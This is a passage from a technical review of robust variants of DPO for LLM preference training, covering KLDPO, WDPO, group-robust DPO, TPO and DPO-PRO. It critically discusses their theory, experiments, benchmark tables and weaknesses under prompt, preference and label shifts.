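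The bound for KLDPO also contains the factor exp(L/λ), where L is the largest possible loss and λ is the lowest temperature the theory allows. Since L is at least 0.69, a temperature of 0.005 makes the factor at least about 10⁶⁰, and no dataset is large enough to make the bound informative.

In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) found a gap in the proof. The proof shows that the measured loss is close to the true loss for any policy fixed in advance, but then applies this result to the policy that training selects, which depends on the same data. A valid argument has to cover all the candidate policies at once. Sahu and Wells give such an argument for their own method and obtain the same n^(−1/4) rate, with the number of features now appearing explicitly in the bound.

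They also prove a rate of n^(−1/2) for that method under further conditions, so robustness doesn't always mean a slower rate. Their method is online and fits differences in reward with a squared loss. In the introduction they extend the faster rate to WDPO and KLDPO, but in their later discussion they expect it to hold only if someone verifies the necessary conditions for the DPO loss. The slower rate may therefore be due to the proof rather than the methods.

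### From fear to anger

Xu and colleagues' first experiment changes the preferences while keeping the prompts the same. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on short texts that express emotions, then used it to generate two completions from the first four tokens of each text. A classifier scored each completion for anger and fear, and a mixture of 10% anger and 90% fear determined which one was more likely to be labelled as preferred. They trained models on these labels and evaluated them with mixtures ranging from all fear to all anger.

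DPO did best near the training mixture, and its reward fell considerably as the weight on anger increased. KLDPO (temperatures from 0.5 to 1) and WDPO (ρ₀ from 50 to 100) had steadier rewards and outperformed DPO under the shift. The pattern was the same when the researchers multiplied the two scores instead of adding them. Sahu and Wells ran the same kind of test on 64 held-out prompts and described the improvements over DPO as modest.

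A worst-case method should produce this pattern, with somewhat worse results near the training mixture and better results far from it, but so would a model that had learned less about fear. By the calculation above, KLDPO's temperatures correspond to DPO with a β of 0.2 to 0.3, while the DPO baseline used 0.1. All the models also trained for 40 passes over the data, long enough for DPO to become very specialised. A DPO baseline with a larger β or fewer passes might have been just as steady.

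### Several objectives from one reward model

The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and prompts from HelpSteer2, a public dataset. The preference labels came from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives. In each of three runs, an equal mixture of two objectives determined which of two responses was preferred. Xu and colleagues then evaluated the trained models on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score.

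Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures in all three runs. In the third run, the training objectives were helpfulness and correctness, so two of the five measures had not shifted. Robust training normally gives up some performance on familiar objectives to protect against unfamiliar ones. An advantage on both kinds of objective suggests that the robust methods trained better for some other reason, or that the baseline was poorly tuned. The objectives may also be too closely related to test robustness severely, since a more correct response will often be more helpful.

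In another test with shifting mixtures, KLDPO did well with temperatures τ of 1 and 5. At τ = 5, a record with a loss of 2.0 gets only 1.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.2. Such mild reweighting should barely differ from DPO, so it is harder to attribute the improvement to the adversary.

### Exam questions after preference training

For the largest experiment, Xu and colleagues generated ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and paired the one ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They trained three sizes of Llama model on these pairs and tested them on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of benchmarks with checkable answers. The table gives the scores in per cent. The settings were τ = 0.05 and ρ₀ = 0.01 for the 1B model, τ = ρ₀ = 0.005 for the 3B model, and τ = 0.01 for the 8B model.

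| Benchmark | 1B DPO | 1B KLDPO | 1B WDPO | 3B DPO | 3B KLDPO | 3B WDPO | 8B DPO | 8B KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 48 | 56 | 52 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 62 | 75 |
| Big-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 35 | 36 | 36 | 45 | 46 | 45 | 50 | 51 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 19 | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27 | 26 | 25 | 24 | 26 | 25 | 29 | 31 |
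| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 35 | 32 | 34 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 44 | 36 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 17 | 18 | 19 | 30 | 32 | 30 | 33 | 37 |

KLDPO's gains on IFEval and MATH are large. Most other differences are a point or two, too small to interpret without repeated runs. The clearest loss is on MuSR, where KLDPO scored 8 points below DPO with the 8B model, and 10 points below it at τ = 0.005. Much of that loss came from puzzles about where characters would look for an object. Accuracy on these fell from 40% to 26%. With the 1B model, both robust methods scored slightly below DPO on GPQA and MuSR, and WDPO lost two points on MATH with the 3B model.

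The MATH results for DPO are suspicious because the 8B model solved 3% of the problems after DPO, while the 1B model solved 8%. A larger model of the same family should be much better at mathematics, so DPO probably damaged this ability or changed the answers' format so that the automatic grader rejected them. KLDPO's score of 22% might then mean only that it did less damage. The Llama models' scores before preference training would settle the question, but the paper's tables don't include them.

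The equivalence with a larger β also suggests that KLDPO protects against excessive training rather than against a particular shift in the data. At temperatures of 0.01 and 0.005, KLDPO would correspond to DPO with a β of about 1 and 2, a hundred or more times the baseline's value. With a β that large, the policy would hardly move from the instruction-tuned model and would keep most of its skills, which is useful to a developer. These benchmarks also mark answers as right or wrong, so they don't show whether people with different tastes would prefer the robust models' answers.

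### A total variation limit, aimed at new prompts

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* targets prompt shift and applies its total variation limit to reward models and PPO as well as to DPO. At each step, the algorithm finds the worst-case weights for the examples in the current batch within the chosen radius, then uses them to update the model.

The adversary sets these weights by moving probability from the records with the lowest losses to the single record with the highest loss. For the three records in the earlier table, a radius of 0.2 changes the equal weights to 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. The middle record keeps its weight, whereas KLDPO would reduce it. At a radius of 1, the record with the highest loss in each batch gets all the weight.

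Total variation distance remains finite when a distribution includes new prompts, so in principle this adversary could introduce them. The algorithm rules this out by weighting only records already in the batch. The weights apply to whole records, including their responses and labels, so the algorithm is not specific to prompts.

The paper proves, again for log-linear policies, that the algorithm gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case loss. Its bound requires a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² and a batch size that also grows roughly as 1/ε², so the total number of record draws grows roughly as 1/ε⁴.

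In the main experiment, the researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They tested it on new comparisons from that dataset and on two other datasets: HHH Alignment, which covers helpful, honest and harmless answers, and MT-Bench, which covers conversations. The scores are apparently the percentage of pairs the model ranks correctly.

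| Radius | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The best results on the two new datasets are 1.4 and 3.3 points above DPO, but they occur at different radii. A developer who doesn't know what prompts are coming couldn't use the test scores to choose between those radii. A radius of 0.8 improves both results, by 1.4 and 2.4 points, but a radius of 1 lowers the HHH Alignment score by nearly 5 points.

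Scores improved at least as much on the familiar data as on the unfamiliar data. On Unified-Feedback, the score rose with every increase in the radius, gaining 3.6 points in total. Training on the worst record in each batch thus beat training on all of them, even when the test data came from the same source. As with ArmoRM, the method seems more to have improved training than to have traded average performance for safety. DPO also scored higher on both new datasets than on Unified-Feedback, by 8.3 points on HHH Alignment and 0.2 on MT-Bench, so there was no drop in this test for a robust method to repair. The test measures how well the model ranks answers rather than how well it writes them, so it is only weak evidence about the answers the model would give.

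Explicit reward models performed worse when training was too cautious, as expected. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning, their average score rose from 72.3% with standard training to 72.9% at a radius of 0.2, a difference within the margin of error. It then fell to 61.0% at 0.4 and 46.4% at 1. These results contrast with those for DPO on Unified-Feedback, so a radius that works for one kind of model may work very badly for another.

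### Responses from people and from machines

A worst-case adversary emphasises high-loss records even when they are mislabelled. In *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to direct the adversary towards more useful records. They addressed response shift, in which a dataset mixes answers people prefer with synthetic answers from language models, and a model trained on it learns the patterns of the synthetic answers.

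DoRA first trains small classifiers to recognise responses from the preferred source. It then scores each record by how closely its responses resemble that source, and multiplies the record's loss by that score before the exponential reweighting. A record with a high loss but a low score therefore gets little extra weight.

Zhu and colleagues tested DoRA with several training losses, including a version of DPO that ranks four responses at once. With Mistral-7B and GPT-4o as the judge, DoRA raised this version's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses from 75.0% to 78.0% on dialogue and from 53.3% to 55.3% on summaries. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 1.5 points on dialogue and 4.5 points on summaries. On UltraFeedback, where the preferred responses come from several models, DoRA lowered DPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 18.8% to 18.3%.

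The experiments also included plain exponential reweighting without the classifiers, which is essentially KLDPO's adversary at a temperature of 1. The table shows win rates for Mistral-7B. RRHF and LIRE are other methods that learn from ranked lists of responses.

| Training loss | Dialogue, ordinary | Dialogue, reweighted | Summaries, ordinary | Summaries, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for ranked lists | 75.0% | 76.0% | 53.3% | 54.0% |
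| RRHF | 76.5% | 77.0% | 70.0% | 52.8% |
| LIRE | 72.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

DPO's gains of a point or less are too small to distinguish from noise, and the other two methods lost heavily on summaries. The logistic loss may have protected DPO, because it limits how much any one pair can influence the model. These tests used prompts from the same datasets as the training data, so they don't measure behaviour on prompts from other datasets. But they make it less likely that exponential reweighting helps regardless of the loss.

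DoRA's advantage over plain reweighting depends on developers knowing which responses came from people and which from a model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that older or openly collected datasets often lack this information.

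## Training against the worst mix of user groups and the worst rewording of prompts

Group-robust DPO lets the adversary change only the proportions of known groups, as Hu and colleagues suggested. TPO adds an adversary that alters prompts and another that flips labels. In tests on small models, TPO usually ranked responses more accurately than DPO after mild, artificial shifts. On the model with the clearest results, most of the gain came from training against tiny changes to the prompts' embeddings. None of these controlled tests used a new task or domain.

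### A weight for each group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assume that every record shows which group it came from, such as the annotator's country. They give each group g a weight α_g, with the weights summing to one, and solve:

minimise over π: the maximum over α of the sum over g of α_g · (average DPO loss on group g)

The adversary maximizes the loss by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the objective equals the worst group's loss. The adversary can't give weight to a group that is missing from the data.

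The prompt also includes the user's group, so the model can learn to give professionals terse answers and beginners detailed ones. This requires developers to know each user's group at deployment. With unlimited data, ordinary DPO would fit a flexible enough model to each group separately, so the groups would not conflict. Ramesh and colleagues prove a related result for RLHF, that maximising the worst group's KL-penalised reward leads to the same policy as maximising the average. They therefore apply the weights to the loss that fits the preferences. Even there, the weights matter only when limited capacity, data or training time keeps the model from fitting every group well.

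Training alternates between updating the group weights and updating the model. The algorithm multiplies each group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The table shows two such steps with η = 0.5.

| | Professionals | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss at step 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Multiplier | 1.22 | 1.57 |
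| Weight after step 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Loss at step 2 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Multiplier | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| Weight after step 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Between the two steps the model trains on the weighted loss, which lowers the beginners' loss and slightly raises the professionals'. The multipliers accumulate, so the weights reflect each group's total past loss. Beginners would keep their weight of 0.60 if the two losses became equal, and it would fall only once the professionals' loss was higher. If professionals had supplied 80% of the data, DPO would have given beginners a weight of 0.20 throughout.

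The published algorithm draws one record at a time. With an 80/20 split, a beginner's record is drawn one time in five, so the algorithm multiplies that record's loss and gradient by five. For log-linear policies, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the average of the parameters visited during training approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T over T steps. Log-linear policies include language models in which only the last layer is fine-tuned.

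### Synthetic groups and five countries

The only direct test against DPO in that work uses synthetic data, with two groups, eight possible actions and 300 comparisons. In the main scenario, one group supplied 80% of the comparisons. The groups also differed in difficulty, because one compared very different actions and the other very similar ones. Over 20 random seeds, group-robust DPO had a lower worst-group loss than DPO, and the actions it chose for the worst-served group were closer to the best available.

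The robust method also beat a simpler baseline that weights each group by the inverse of its size. The gap was smaller when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large, the baseline was identical to DPO, and the robust method beat it. Adaptive weights are therefore most useful when some groups are harder to learn than others.

For the test on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with the IPO loss and compared this robust version with ordinary IPO, so the experiment does not directly test DPO. They used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named a country, and Gemma-2B learned to prefer that country's most common answer to another option. Across five seeds, the robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country.

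Its weights rose for the two countries that the model had handled worst before preference training. If the group numbers follow the paper's order of countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so weighting by inverse size would have lowered its weight. Each test set had only about 30 to 70 questions per country, so the standard error of one country's accuracy on a single test set is five to eight percentage points.

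Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method has little advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that it can lower average performance. They offer a setting that blends the worst-group objective with fixed group weights. In a synthetic test with the IPO loss, shifting the blend towards the worst-group objective lowered the worst group's loss but raised the average loss.

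Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, applied group-robust DPO to questions about European financial regulation. They trained Llama 3.2 to prefer sound answers to ones with wrong citations or invented claims. They conclude that DPO and group-robust DPO both offer a better trade-off than SFT, with more concise answers and more accurate citations. This conclusion gives no clear reason to choose one DPO method over the other. The 100 test questions came from the same two regulators as the training questions, so the domain did not shift.

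*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses a similar adversary to choose the weights on objectives such as harmlessness and humour, but its method trains online with reinforcement learning.

### Why worst-group training can fail

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that worst-group training of large networks can have almost no benefit without strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. They tested classifiers on Waterbirds, which shows birds against backgrounds that usually match their habitat; CelebA, where the task is to identify celebrities' hair colour; and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

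| Dataset | Ordinary training, to convergence | Worst-group training, to convergence | Ordinary training, stopped early | Worst-group training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

At convergence, both kinds of model classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. When every group's loss is close to zero, reweighting the groups barely changes the total loss, so the same model nearly minimises both objectives. The remaining errors come from poor generalisation to new members of small groups, which the training loss does not measure. CelebA, for instance, has 162,770 training images but only 1,387 of blond men.

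Stopping early leaves some training errors, and the group weights determine which groups they fall in. Early stopping lowered average accuracy by at most about three points. A heavy penalty on large parameter values worked equally well for the two image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, because models tend to generalise worse on small groups. When combined with the parameter penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

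Preference datasets create the same risk, since a large network can memorise their labels. A single pass over the data works much like early stopping. A run of 40 passes, as in the emotion experiment by Xu and colleagues, could leave the group weights with little effect.

### TPO's three adversaries

Jian and Yang argue that group weights are not enough, because prompts and judgements can also change within a group. TPO therefore nests three maximisations:

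minimise over θ: the maximum over group weights ω of the sum over g of ω_g · R_g

R_g = the maximum over prompt distributions of the average of (the maximum over labels of the DPO loss)

No adversary uses up another's allowance, so the maximisations can proceed from the inside out.

The innermost adversary may flip a share ρ of the label on each pair. Flipping a label changes the loss from log(1 + e^(−m)) to log(1 + e^m), where m is the margin, and the difference is exactly m. The worst-case loss is therefore:

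label-robust loss = −log σ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0)

When the margin is negative, a flip would lower the loss, so the adversary leaves the label alone. Unlike DPO's loss, this one has a minimum, where σ(−m) = ρ:

target margin = log( (1 − ρ)/ρ )

When ρ = 0.05, the target is 2.94, at which the model assigns 95% probability to the observed judgement. The target falls to 1.39 when ρ = 0.2 and to zero when ρ is 0.5 or more.

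The penalty makes the model less confident but does not prepare it for any particular change in people's preferences. Suppose a share p of people prefer one response. With unlimited data, a flexible model trained on the label-robust loss predicts a share of p · (1 − ρ), provided that p · (1 − ρ) exceeds one half. At ρ = 0.05, if 80% of people prefer a response, the model predicts 76% and still favours that response.

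The middle adversary changes the embeddings of the prompt's tokens by an amount δ, while the two responses and the label stay as they are. It looks for the δ that gives the highest value of:

label-robust loss at the changed prompt − (γ/2) · ‖δ‖²

The constant γ penalises large changes δ to the embeddings, and the radius ρ_X limits them to ‖δ‖² ≤ 2ρ_X. WDPO penalises the steepness of the loss, whereas TPO trains directly on the changed embeddings.

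The outer adversary updates the group weights with the same multiplicative rule as group-robust DPO, but keeps them within a total variation distance ρ_ω of the training proportions. Jian and Yang prove that, for log-linear policies, the parameter error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the smallest group, so more data from the other groups does not improve the bound.

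### One training iteration

Suppose professionals supply 80% of the data and beginners 20%, with ρ = 0.05, ρ_ω = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1 for the group weights. Each iteration has three stages.

1. The algorithm changes the prompts. For a professional's pair with a margin of 0.50, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt embeddings and moves them in the direction that raises the loss. Both responses and the frozen reference policy use the changed prompt. If the margin falls to 0.40, the DPO loss rises from 0.47 to 0.51. The label penalty adds 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, for a total of 0.53.
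2. The algorithm updates the group weights. If the average loss is 0.53 for professionals and 0.73 for beginners, the beginners' weight rises from 0.200 to 0.203. With the same gap at every step, it would reach its limit of 0.30 after about 27 steps.
3. The algorithm updates the language model by gradient descent, with the changed prompts and group weights held fixed. Before the group weight is applied, the professional's pair has a gradient weight of σ(−0.40) − 0.05 = 0.35, compared with 0.38 under DPO.

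In their main tests, Jian and Yang took only one gradient step on each prompt, with a step size of 0.001. The γ penalty does not affect that step, because its gradient is zero at the starting point. The radius matters only if the step would cross it. Even the smallest radius they tried allows a total change of 0.014, so the gradient would need a norm above 14 to exceed it. This may be why accuracy rose as the radius grew from very small values and then quickly levelled off.

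The prompt stage also accounts for most of the extra training time. With a 1-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, TPO took about 15 minutes longer than DPO on two H100 processors, and the prompt stage took about 10 of those minutes.

### Tests on four artificial shifts

Jian and Yang extended the fear-and-anger experiment by Xu and colleagues to newer models and more kinds of shift. For each text, they sampled eight completions of the first four tokens and paired the highest-scoring completion with the lowest. The score weighted anger at 20% and fear at 80%. They then changed the test data in four ways.

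- For group shift, they used a clustering algorithm to sort the records into six groups by similarity. The groups made up between 3% and 40% of the training data but equal shares of the test data.
- For prompt shift, they replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, drawing on a list of six words that included "happy" and "afraid".
- For preference shift, they changed the weights to 80% anger and 20% fear.
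- For combined shift, they made all three changes at once.

The table shows preference accuracy, the percentage of pairs that a model ranks correctly, averaged over three runs. "Worst" means the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group. The models are Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

| Test data | Qwen DPO, average | Qwen TPO, average | Qwen DPO, worst | Qwen TPO, worst | Llama DPO, average | Llama TPO, average | Llama DPO, worst | Llama TPO, worst |
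|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.87 | 86.95 | 77.78 | 85.12 | 88.75 | 90.57 | 86.19 | 87.55 |
| Group | 81.80 | 84.61 | 76.15 | 81.65 | 88.23 | 89.11 | 83.44 | 83.50 |
| Prompt | 83.17 | 85.47 | 76.98 | 82.56 | 87.81 | 89.14 | 85.43 | 86.70 |
| Preference | 82.93 | 85.44 | 78.16 | 82.34 | 86.91 | 88.25 | 81.42 | 81.31 |
| Combined | 82.60 | 85.25 | 76.40 | 79.94 | 87.44 | 88.31 | 82.61 | 83.19 |

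On Qwen under combined shift, TPO's lead is 2.65 points on average and 3.54 points for the worst group. Both leads are more than three standard errors, though the standard errors are uncertain because there were only three runs. On Llama, the worst-group gain averages only 0.45 points across the four shifts, while DPO's worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.8 to 2.4 points between runs.

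Jian and Yang also tested 3-billion-parameter models, and the two model families behaved differently.

| Model | TPO's gain without shift | TPO's mean gain across the four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.08 | 2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.09 | 3.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.82 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.31 | 5.24 |

With Qwen, most of the gain appears only when the data change, which looks like protection against shift. The Llama models gained at least as much without any shift, which suggests that TPO simply trained them better. Tuning may have contributed, because Jian and Yang chose TPO's settings from a grid of up to 640 combinations, and DPO has none of those settings. They chose them on unshifted validation data, so the shifted test sets did not influence the choice.

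The shifts were also mild. Under the combined shift, DPO's average accuracy fell by 4.3 points on Qwen and 1.3 on Llama. On each model, one of the single shifts hurt DPO more than all three together. DPO still ranked 83% to 87% of pairs correctly after the weights on anger and fear were swapped, probably because many pairs contrast an emotional completion with a flat one, and both scoring rules favour the emotional one.

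The group test applies the same scoring rule to all six groups, so it does not represent users with different tastes. It does go beyond the adversary's limits, because moving from the training proportions to equal shares is a total variation distance of 0.32, and the largest radius in the search was 0.2.

### How much each adversary contributes

Jian and Yang also trained versions of TPO with only one adversary active. These are the Qwen2.5-0.5B results.

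| Active adversary | Group shift, worst group | Combined shift, average | Combined shift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 76.15 | 82.60 | 76.40 |
| Groups | 76.76 | 82.06 | 76.11 |
| Labels | 77.98 | 83.24 | 76.11 |
| Prompts | 80.43 | 84.37 | 79.65 |
| All three | 81.65 | 85.25 | 79.94 |

Under combined shift, the prompt adversary alone achieved two thirds of TPO's average gain and more than nine tenths of its worst-group gain. It also outperformed the group adversary under group shift and the label adversary under preference shift. These results would be unexpected if each adversary protected mainly against its own kind of shift. The prompt adversary's embedding changes probably act as general regularisation by making it harder for the model to rely on the exact details of a four-token prompt.

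The version with only group weights is the closest available comparison of group-robust DPO with DPO on text, although its weights were more constrained than in the original method. Its worst-group accuracy was about the same as DPO's, even without a shift (77.27%, against 77.78%). This fits the finding by Sagawa and colleagues that group weights need regularisation to be effective, but the tight limit on the weights could also explain it. On Llama-3.2-1B, all three single-adversary versions had average accuracies within half a percentage point of DPO's under combined shift. WDPO, which also works through the embeddings, beat DPO on Qwen but not on Llama.

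### Flipped labels and exam questions

In another test, Jian and Yang reversed 10% to 40% of the training labels and left the test labels correct. They used Llama-3.2-1B and switched off the group and prompt adversaries. When they reversed pairs at random, TPO generally beat DPO, but rDPO, a method designed for random label errors, did best. When they reversed the pairs with the largest reward differences, TPO beat all the other methods at the higher error rates.

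The cap on the margin is a plausible cause, since it stops the model from becoming very confident in any label, including a false one. But the cap doesn't help while the model still ranks the two responses opposite to a false label. At a margin of −2, the label penalty is zero, and the pair's gradient is as large as it would be under DPO.

To test performance on other tasks, Jian and Yang trained three Llama models for one pass on UltraFeedback prompts, using the dataset's own categories as groups, and evaluated them on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The clearest gains were on IFEval, which tests instruction following. With the best of three values for ρ, scores rose from 51.3% to 53.1% for the 1B model, from 61.5% to 65.6% for the 3B model and from 75.4% to 79.6% for the 8B model. Choosing the best ρ after seeing the scores inflates these gains, and with ρ = 0 the 1B model scored slightly below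 DPO. On the other five benchmarks, nearly all differences were under a point, though on MATH they ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4.

The 8B DPO model in this study scored 19.5% on MATH and 75.4% on IFEval, whereas the one trained by Xu and colleagues scored 3% and 62%. Their KLDPO model scored 22% and 75%, about the same as this study's DPO model. The two studies used different training data, and β was ten times as large in this one, but the comparison still supports the suspicion that training damaged the earlier DPO baseline.

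### Small embedding changes and new domains

Jian and Yang defend their prompt adversary mainly on practical grounds. Like WDPO, TPO works on embeddings because gradient ascent cannot search over text directly. Earlier researchers had used perturbed embeddings to make language classifiers more robust, and moving each record a limited distance fits the Wasserstein framework. Jian and Yang call the method a practical approximation that may miss some kinds of real variation, and suggest token substitutions or paraphrases as a next step.

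The approximation suits rewording. If a user writes "glad" instead of "happy", the same response should usually still win, and TPO trains the model to predict this. But TPO's adversaries cannot change the responses, and a model that learned from Reddit posts and then receives a news article faces new candidate summaries as well as a new prompt, and perhaps a different standard for a good summary.

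A larger radius would not solve this. The method assumes the old label remains correct after the prompt changes, which is reasonable for small changes but increasingly doubtful for larger ones. If a request for a recipe with nuts becomes a request for one without them, the response labelled as better is now the worse one. An adversary strong enough to move prompts to a new topic would therefore produce many wrongly labelled examples.

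The prompt adversary could still help indirectly in a new domain. Karouzos and colleagues attributed DPO's large gap between Reddit and news to over-specialisation, which regularisation might reduce whether or not the altered prompts resemble news articles. Running the prompt-only version of TPO on their summarisation task would test this. Comparing the radius with the distance between Reddit posts and news articles in the embedding space would also be useful. Jian and Yang report no such distance, even between a word and its synonym.

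## Training against wrong or changed preference labels

DPO-PRO, from Kim and colleagues, lets the adversary change only the preference judgement on each pair, not the prompts or responses. This makes the model less confident where people disagree. Two other methods for faulty labels, rDPO and Dr. DPO, make the model more confident instead. The right choice depends on whether a surprising label is a mistake or a minority view, and the loss on a pair doesn't show which. Most published tests flip labels at random, which favours methods that treat surprising labels as mistakes.

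### An adversary for the judgement alone

Kim and colleagues chose this adversary because iterative versions of DPO can refresh prompts and responses, whereas noise in human judgement persists. Collecting more labels on the same pair reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share or show whether future users will agree with present ones.

DPO-PRO needs an estimate q of the share of people who prefer the first response to the second. Write m for the margin of the first response over the second, and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the logistic loss. With a share in place of a single label, the DPO loss on the pair is:

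q · ℓ(m) + (1 − q) · ℓ(−m)

The adversary may replace q with any share p that satisfies:

(p − q)² / ( q(1 − q) ) ≤ ρ

The left side is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. The loss is a straight line in p, so the worst p lies at the end of the allowed range that contradicts the model. Since ℓ(−m) and ℓ(m) differ by exactly m, the worst-case loss is:

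DPO-PRO loss = DPO loss + √( ρ · q(1 − q) ) · |m|

The coefficient is smaller if the adversary would otherwise push p below 0 or above 1. With ρ = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.16 for an evenly split pair and 0.03 for a pair on which 99% agree. TPO's label penalty has the same coefficient for every pair.

If 80% of people prefer a response, DPO's best prediction is 80% and DPO-PRO's is 67%. If the share is between 35% and 65%, the DPO-PRO loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so the model treats the pair as a tie. This is a reasonable hedge against a moderate change in taste. Raising β in DPO would instead shrink every margin by the same factor.

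Unlike WDPO and TPO, DPO-PRO adds almost no computation, because its penalty uses only the log-probabilities that DPO already computes. It also solves its worst-case problem exactly. The adversary has a separate limit for each pair, so it can't put nearly all the weight on one unusual pair, as KLDPO's adversary can at a low temperature. But the adversary acts on every pair at once, so a large ρ can still make training too conservative.

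On the most common kind of dataset, which has one label per pair, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. To get values of q between 0 and 1, developers need several votes per pair, repeated answers from a language model acting as judge, or a reward model's scores converted into probabilities. They can also replace 1 with a value such as 0.9, but the penalty coefficient is then the same for every pair. If a judge is confidently wrong, q is close to 0 or 1, where the adversary can correct it least.

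### DPO-PRO with 30% and 60% noise

Kim and colleagues trained Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback. A reward model supplied the true preference share for each pair. They then mixed that share with its opposite, so that at 30% noise a unanimous pair became a 70–30 split. The table shows win rates in per cent against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by a reward model and by GPT-4o-mini.

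| Method | Reward model, no noise | Reward model, 30% | Reward model, 60% | GPT-4o-mini, no noise | GPT-4o-mini, 30% | GPT-4o-mini, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80 | 28.23 | 21.77 | 43.77 | 36.19 | 26.97 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40 | 29.14 | 21.36 | 44.85 | 38.84 | 25.51 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.56 | 27.76 | 22.02 | 43.24 | 35.17 | 28.75 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.31 | 27.70 | 23.21 | 41.71 | 33.33 | 28.98 |
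| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.20 | 27.04 | 24.06 | 40.33 | 33.54 | 27.97 |

The DPO-PRO paper reports that its method beats the baselines on the reward model's scores at every noise level. Its figures contradict this at 30% noise, where DPO and Dr. DPO are ahead of all three versions of DPO-PRO on both measures.

DPO-PRO leads on both measures only at 60% noise, which is an unusual test because reversing more than half the judgements makes the worse response the majority choice on every pair. A model then does better to ignore the data. At this noise level, the share of judgements favouring each response always lies between 40% and 60%, which DPO-PRO treats as a tie at ρ = 0.1. Its loss is therefore already at its minimum before training begins, and its lead over DPO probably reflects how little it learned. A row for the SFT model would have settled the question, but the results table doesn't include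 one.

A second experiment had a more natural source of uncertainty. Llama 3 8B learned to write reward functions for a programme in which health workers phone new and expectant mothers. The model followed instructions such as prioritising young and low-income women. GPT-4o-mini judged each of 9,500 pairs ten times, and the label was the share of judgements favouring each option. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% noise, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Nothing in the method explains why noisier labels would raise DPO-PRO's win rate by nearly 29 points, so the results may vary widely between runs.

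Both experiments used the clean version of the training preferences for testing, so they measure resistance to wrong labels, not to a change in what people want.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is wrong with the same known probability ε, which must be below one half. With m as the margin of the response labelled as preferred, their rDPO loss is:

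rDPO loss = ( (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m) ) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m) − m · ε / (1 − 2ε)

A label is wrong with probability ε. When the loss is averaged over the correct and wrong cases, the terms for the wrong label cancel, leaving the DPO loss on the true label.

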